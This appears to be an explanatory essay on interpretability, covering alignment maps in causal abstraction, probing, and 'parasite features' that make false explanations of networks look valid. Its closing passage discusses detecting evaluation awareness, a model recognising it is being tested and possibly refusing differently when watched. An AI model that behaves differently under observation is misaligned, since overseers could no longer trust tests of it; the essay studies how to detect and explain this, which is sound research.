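The first experiment used the equality task, with lists of four numbers as the objects and an MLP with three layers of 16 units. The trained MLP was right more than 99 per cent of the time. With linear maps, the accuracy of the interventions for the two-step algorithm dropped substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the network no longer keeps B₁ and B₂ separate there. With a ten-layer nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The difference between layers therefore depended on the map. An unrestricted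 map would presumably also make ELMo's two contextual layers tie, just as they tie on mutual information if their vectors are unique.

An untrained MLP cannot do the task, so the theorem does not apply to it. Yet the most complex map reached more than 80 per cent accuracy on the untrained MLP's first layer, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Much of the solution must have come from the map. As the MLP was trained, simpler maps also began to do well.

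Even the nonlinear maps did not align every algorithm. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for an algorithm that only stores the first object and does the rest in one step. When the map was trained on 1,280,000 examples, it got at most 55 per cent of those same examples right, but when it was trained on 1,000, it got more than 99 per cent of them right. The map was probably too small to store the answers for the larger set.

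The same pattern appeared in language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order both times. The models came from Pythia, a family with published checkpoints from throughout training, and had 31 million to 410 million parameters.

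Only the two larger models tested, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. A linear map came close to perfect only with the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's. This makes the linear result look more informative. However, the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may also have learned part of the task.

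The most direct evidence comes from networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen. One task asks whether a formula of the form "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" is true, where P, Q and R each state that two objects are equal. One algorithm computes the two bracketed parts and combines them. Another uses the equivalent formula "Q and (P or R)", computing Q and "P or R" separately before combining them.

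The researchers trained a network to keep the two bracketed parts in separate units of its second layer. With both simple selection and linear maps, this algorithm matched that layer perfectly, while the alternative scored about 75 per cent. When they trained a network to use the alternative, the alternative matched perfectly and the first algorithm scored about 65 per cent. With nonlinear maps, the difference almost disappeared in both cases, so the test could no longer identify which algorithm the network had been trained to use.

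Sutter and his three co-authors compare their problem to the earlier dispute about probes and list several solutions proposed there, including control tasks, Pareto curves and description length. Aryaman Arora and colleagues had already used control tasks with causal abstraction in 2024. Sutter and his co-authors think the probing debate never settled how to weigh accuracy against complexity, and they offer no general rule for alignment maps either. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, a researcher has to examine the trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

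### Whether linear maps are safe

Restricting the map to linear functions rules out the lookup table in the proof, but not every misleading result. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already warned that an intervention can change a model's output as if it had changed a feature, while working through a pathway that is normally dormant.

This can happen in a network with two relevant units. The first unit is −1 or 1 depending on the feature, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on every ordinary input, but would change the output if it were active. Suppose the researcher again uses the sum and the difference of the units as the new variables and copies the sum. If the base state is (−1, 0) and the source state is (1, 0), the sum changes from −1 to 1 and the difference stays at −1. The new state is (0, 1), so the second unit is active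 and the output changes.

Copying either unit alone would have had no effect, because the first unit does not influence the output and the second has the same value in both runs. The researcher might still conclude that the network stores the feature in the sum and uses it from there.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. The method could therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. The reply also attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how they trained and evaluated their interventions. Geiger was also an author of the version of Makelov's paper published in 2024.

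The disagreement depends partly on what the intervention is for. In the two-unit example, copying the sum controls the output, so it is a valid way to steer the network. But it is a wrong account of how the network normally produces its output, because the second unit is never active in ordinary use.

Such a mistake can also happen without a dormant pathway. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which a linear map joins two unrelated directions that are both present in normal operation. One distinguishes between inputs, and the other steers the output. Pimentel also co-wrote this paper.

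Their introductory example is a language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. No other part of the model uses this neuron. Another direction determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. An alignment map that combines the two can make the subject's gender appear to control the verb, so that "The man next to the counter" is followed by "is" and "The woman next to the counter" by "are".

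For example, suppose the gender neuron is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and the verb is singular when the number direction is negative. The man's state is (−3, −1) and the woman's is (3, −1). If the researcher copies the sum of the two values from the woman's run into the man's and keeps their difference fixed, the man's state becomes (0, 2) and the model writes "are".

This version would fail a thorough test. When both runs have a woman as the subject, copying the sum changes nothing, so the model still outputs "is" where the false rule predicts "are". But Sutter and colleagues also found parasite features in two real tasks, syntactic agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a correct explanation but not sufficient.

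Networks often contain directions from which such features can be built. Ravichander and colleagues had shown that networks encode properties they do not need, and each of these properties can supply a direction that distinguishes inputs without affecting the output. Deciding when two directions are unrelated in the required sense remains difficult. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to define for a neural network and instead propose conditions that they think should usually be enough.

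### Accepting the theorem and asking for prediction

Geiger and colleagues accept the 2025 theorem and connect it to an older argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that, under a loose definition of implementation, ordinary physical systems implement computations that nobody would attribute to them. David Chalmers replied that a system implements a computation only if its parts correspond to the computation's parts and have the same causal relations. The theorem's alignment maps meet this stricter requirement, yet they still fit every algorithm.

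Geiger and colleagues leave the definition of implementation unchanged but argue that some true statements about implementation are poor explanations. They compare the two-step algorithm with a circuit that computes the final answer D₂ directly from all four inputs. The circuit also computes D₁, which records whether the first two objects match, but its output depends only on D₂. A researcher can recover both variables of the two-step algorithm by setting B₁ to D₁, and B₂ to 1 when D₁ equals D₂ and to 0 otherwise. Under this translation, the circuit implements the two-step algorithm, although it never compares the last two objects as a separate step. The translation is nonlinear but very simple, so even a small map can give a misleading account.

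Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should predict what a system will do in new situations. A child who has learned the two-step algorithm with shapes and faces should also manage shapes and arrows, as long as the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate variables in language models and found that this helped predict the models' answers to altered versions of a task, such as one with a price in a different currency.

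The experiments with Pythia include such a test. In the main experiment, the training and test sentences were different but could contain the same names. When the researchers used separate sets of names, they could no longer align the algorithm with the random model, even with a nonlinear map. With the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. The map for the random model had probably learned something about particular names, as a probe on a control task learns the labels of particular words.

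However, new inputs do not always expose a false account. In the experiments with P, Q and R, the objects were random lists of numbers, so the test inputs were almost certainly absent from the map's training data. The nonlinear maps still supported the algorithm that the network had not been trained to use. The new names were a harder test because they differed systematically from the names in the training data. A researcher who relies on generalisation must therefore decide how different the new inputs should be. Geiger and colleagues also expect the right restriction on maps to vary between systems and tasks.

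In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (October 2026), Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger consider representations in which each concept occupies its own block of variables. They prove that a researcher can apply any invertible transformation within a block, however nonlinear, and also move variables to new positions, without breaking any causal account based on those blocks. Every other invertible transformation breaks at least one such account.

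To illustrate, they take two variables, X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1, and replace X₁ with a variable Y₁ that is 1 when X₁ and X₂ differ and 0 otherwise. Setting X₁ to 0 then means setting Y₁ to the value of X₂, so a change that used to involve only one variable now depends on another.

Translating the circuit with D₁ and D₂ involves the same kind of mixing. Even a linear map can mislead if it combines gender with number. A nonlinear map can be safe so long as it only rearranges the inside of a block. But Zaghw and colleagues assume that the researcher already knows which block corresponds to which concept, and an alignment map is meant to find those blocks.

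### Choosing the test for the purpose

Neuroscientists trained probes on brain activity before computer scientists applied them to artificial networks. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) uses this history to guide the design of probes for networks. It concludes from a successful probe only that the system contains information about a property and that later computations could use it.

Neuroscientists have not agreed on the right reader either. Geiger and colleagues report that linear readers are common in the field because another part of the brain could plausibly extract the same information. Some researchers still consider linear readers too permissive, and others too restrictive.

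A successful probe is enough for a detector, which only needs information that it can extract reliably. An explanation of a model's behaviour also needs evidence that the model uses the information, and uses it in the way the explanation describes.

Noël's 2026 study of evaluation awareness in language models shows the difference. Suppose a developer wants an alarm for when a model recognises that someone is testing it. The alarm has to work on new prompts and do better than a simple reading of the text. A complex probe that does both is acceptable, whether or not the model acts on the signal. Noël's comparison with meaningless directions is the right kind of check. The developer would also have to repeat it after further training, because the model could lose an unused signal without any visible change in its behaviour.

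Now suppose the developer claims that the model refuses harmful requests because it knows it is being tested. The alarm's accuracy is little evidence for or against this claim. To test it, the developer has to change the supposed awareness signal and see whether the refusals change too. Even then, the chosen direction might combine a trace of the test that the model does not use with a separate direction that controls refusal, like gender and number in the parasite example. The developer could use such a direction to increase or reduce refusals and still be wrong about why the model refuses.
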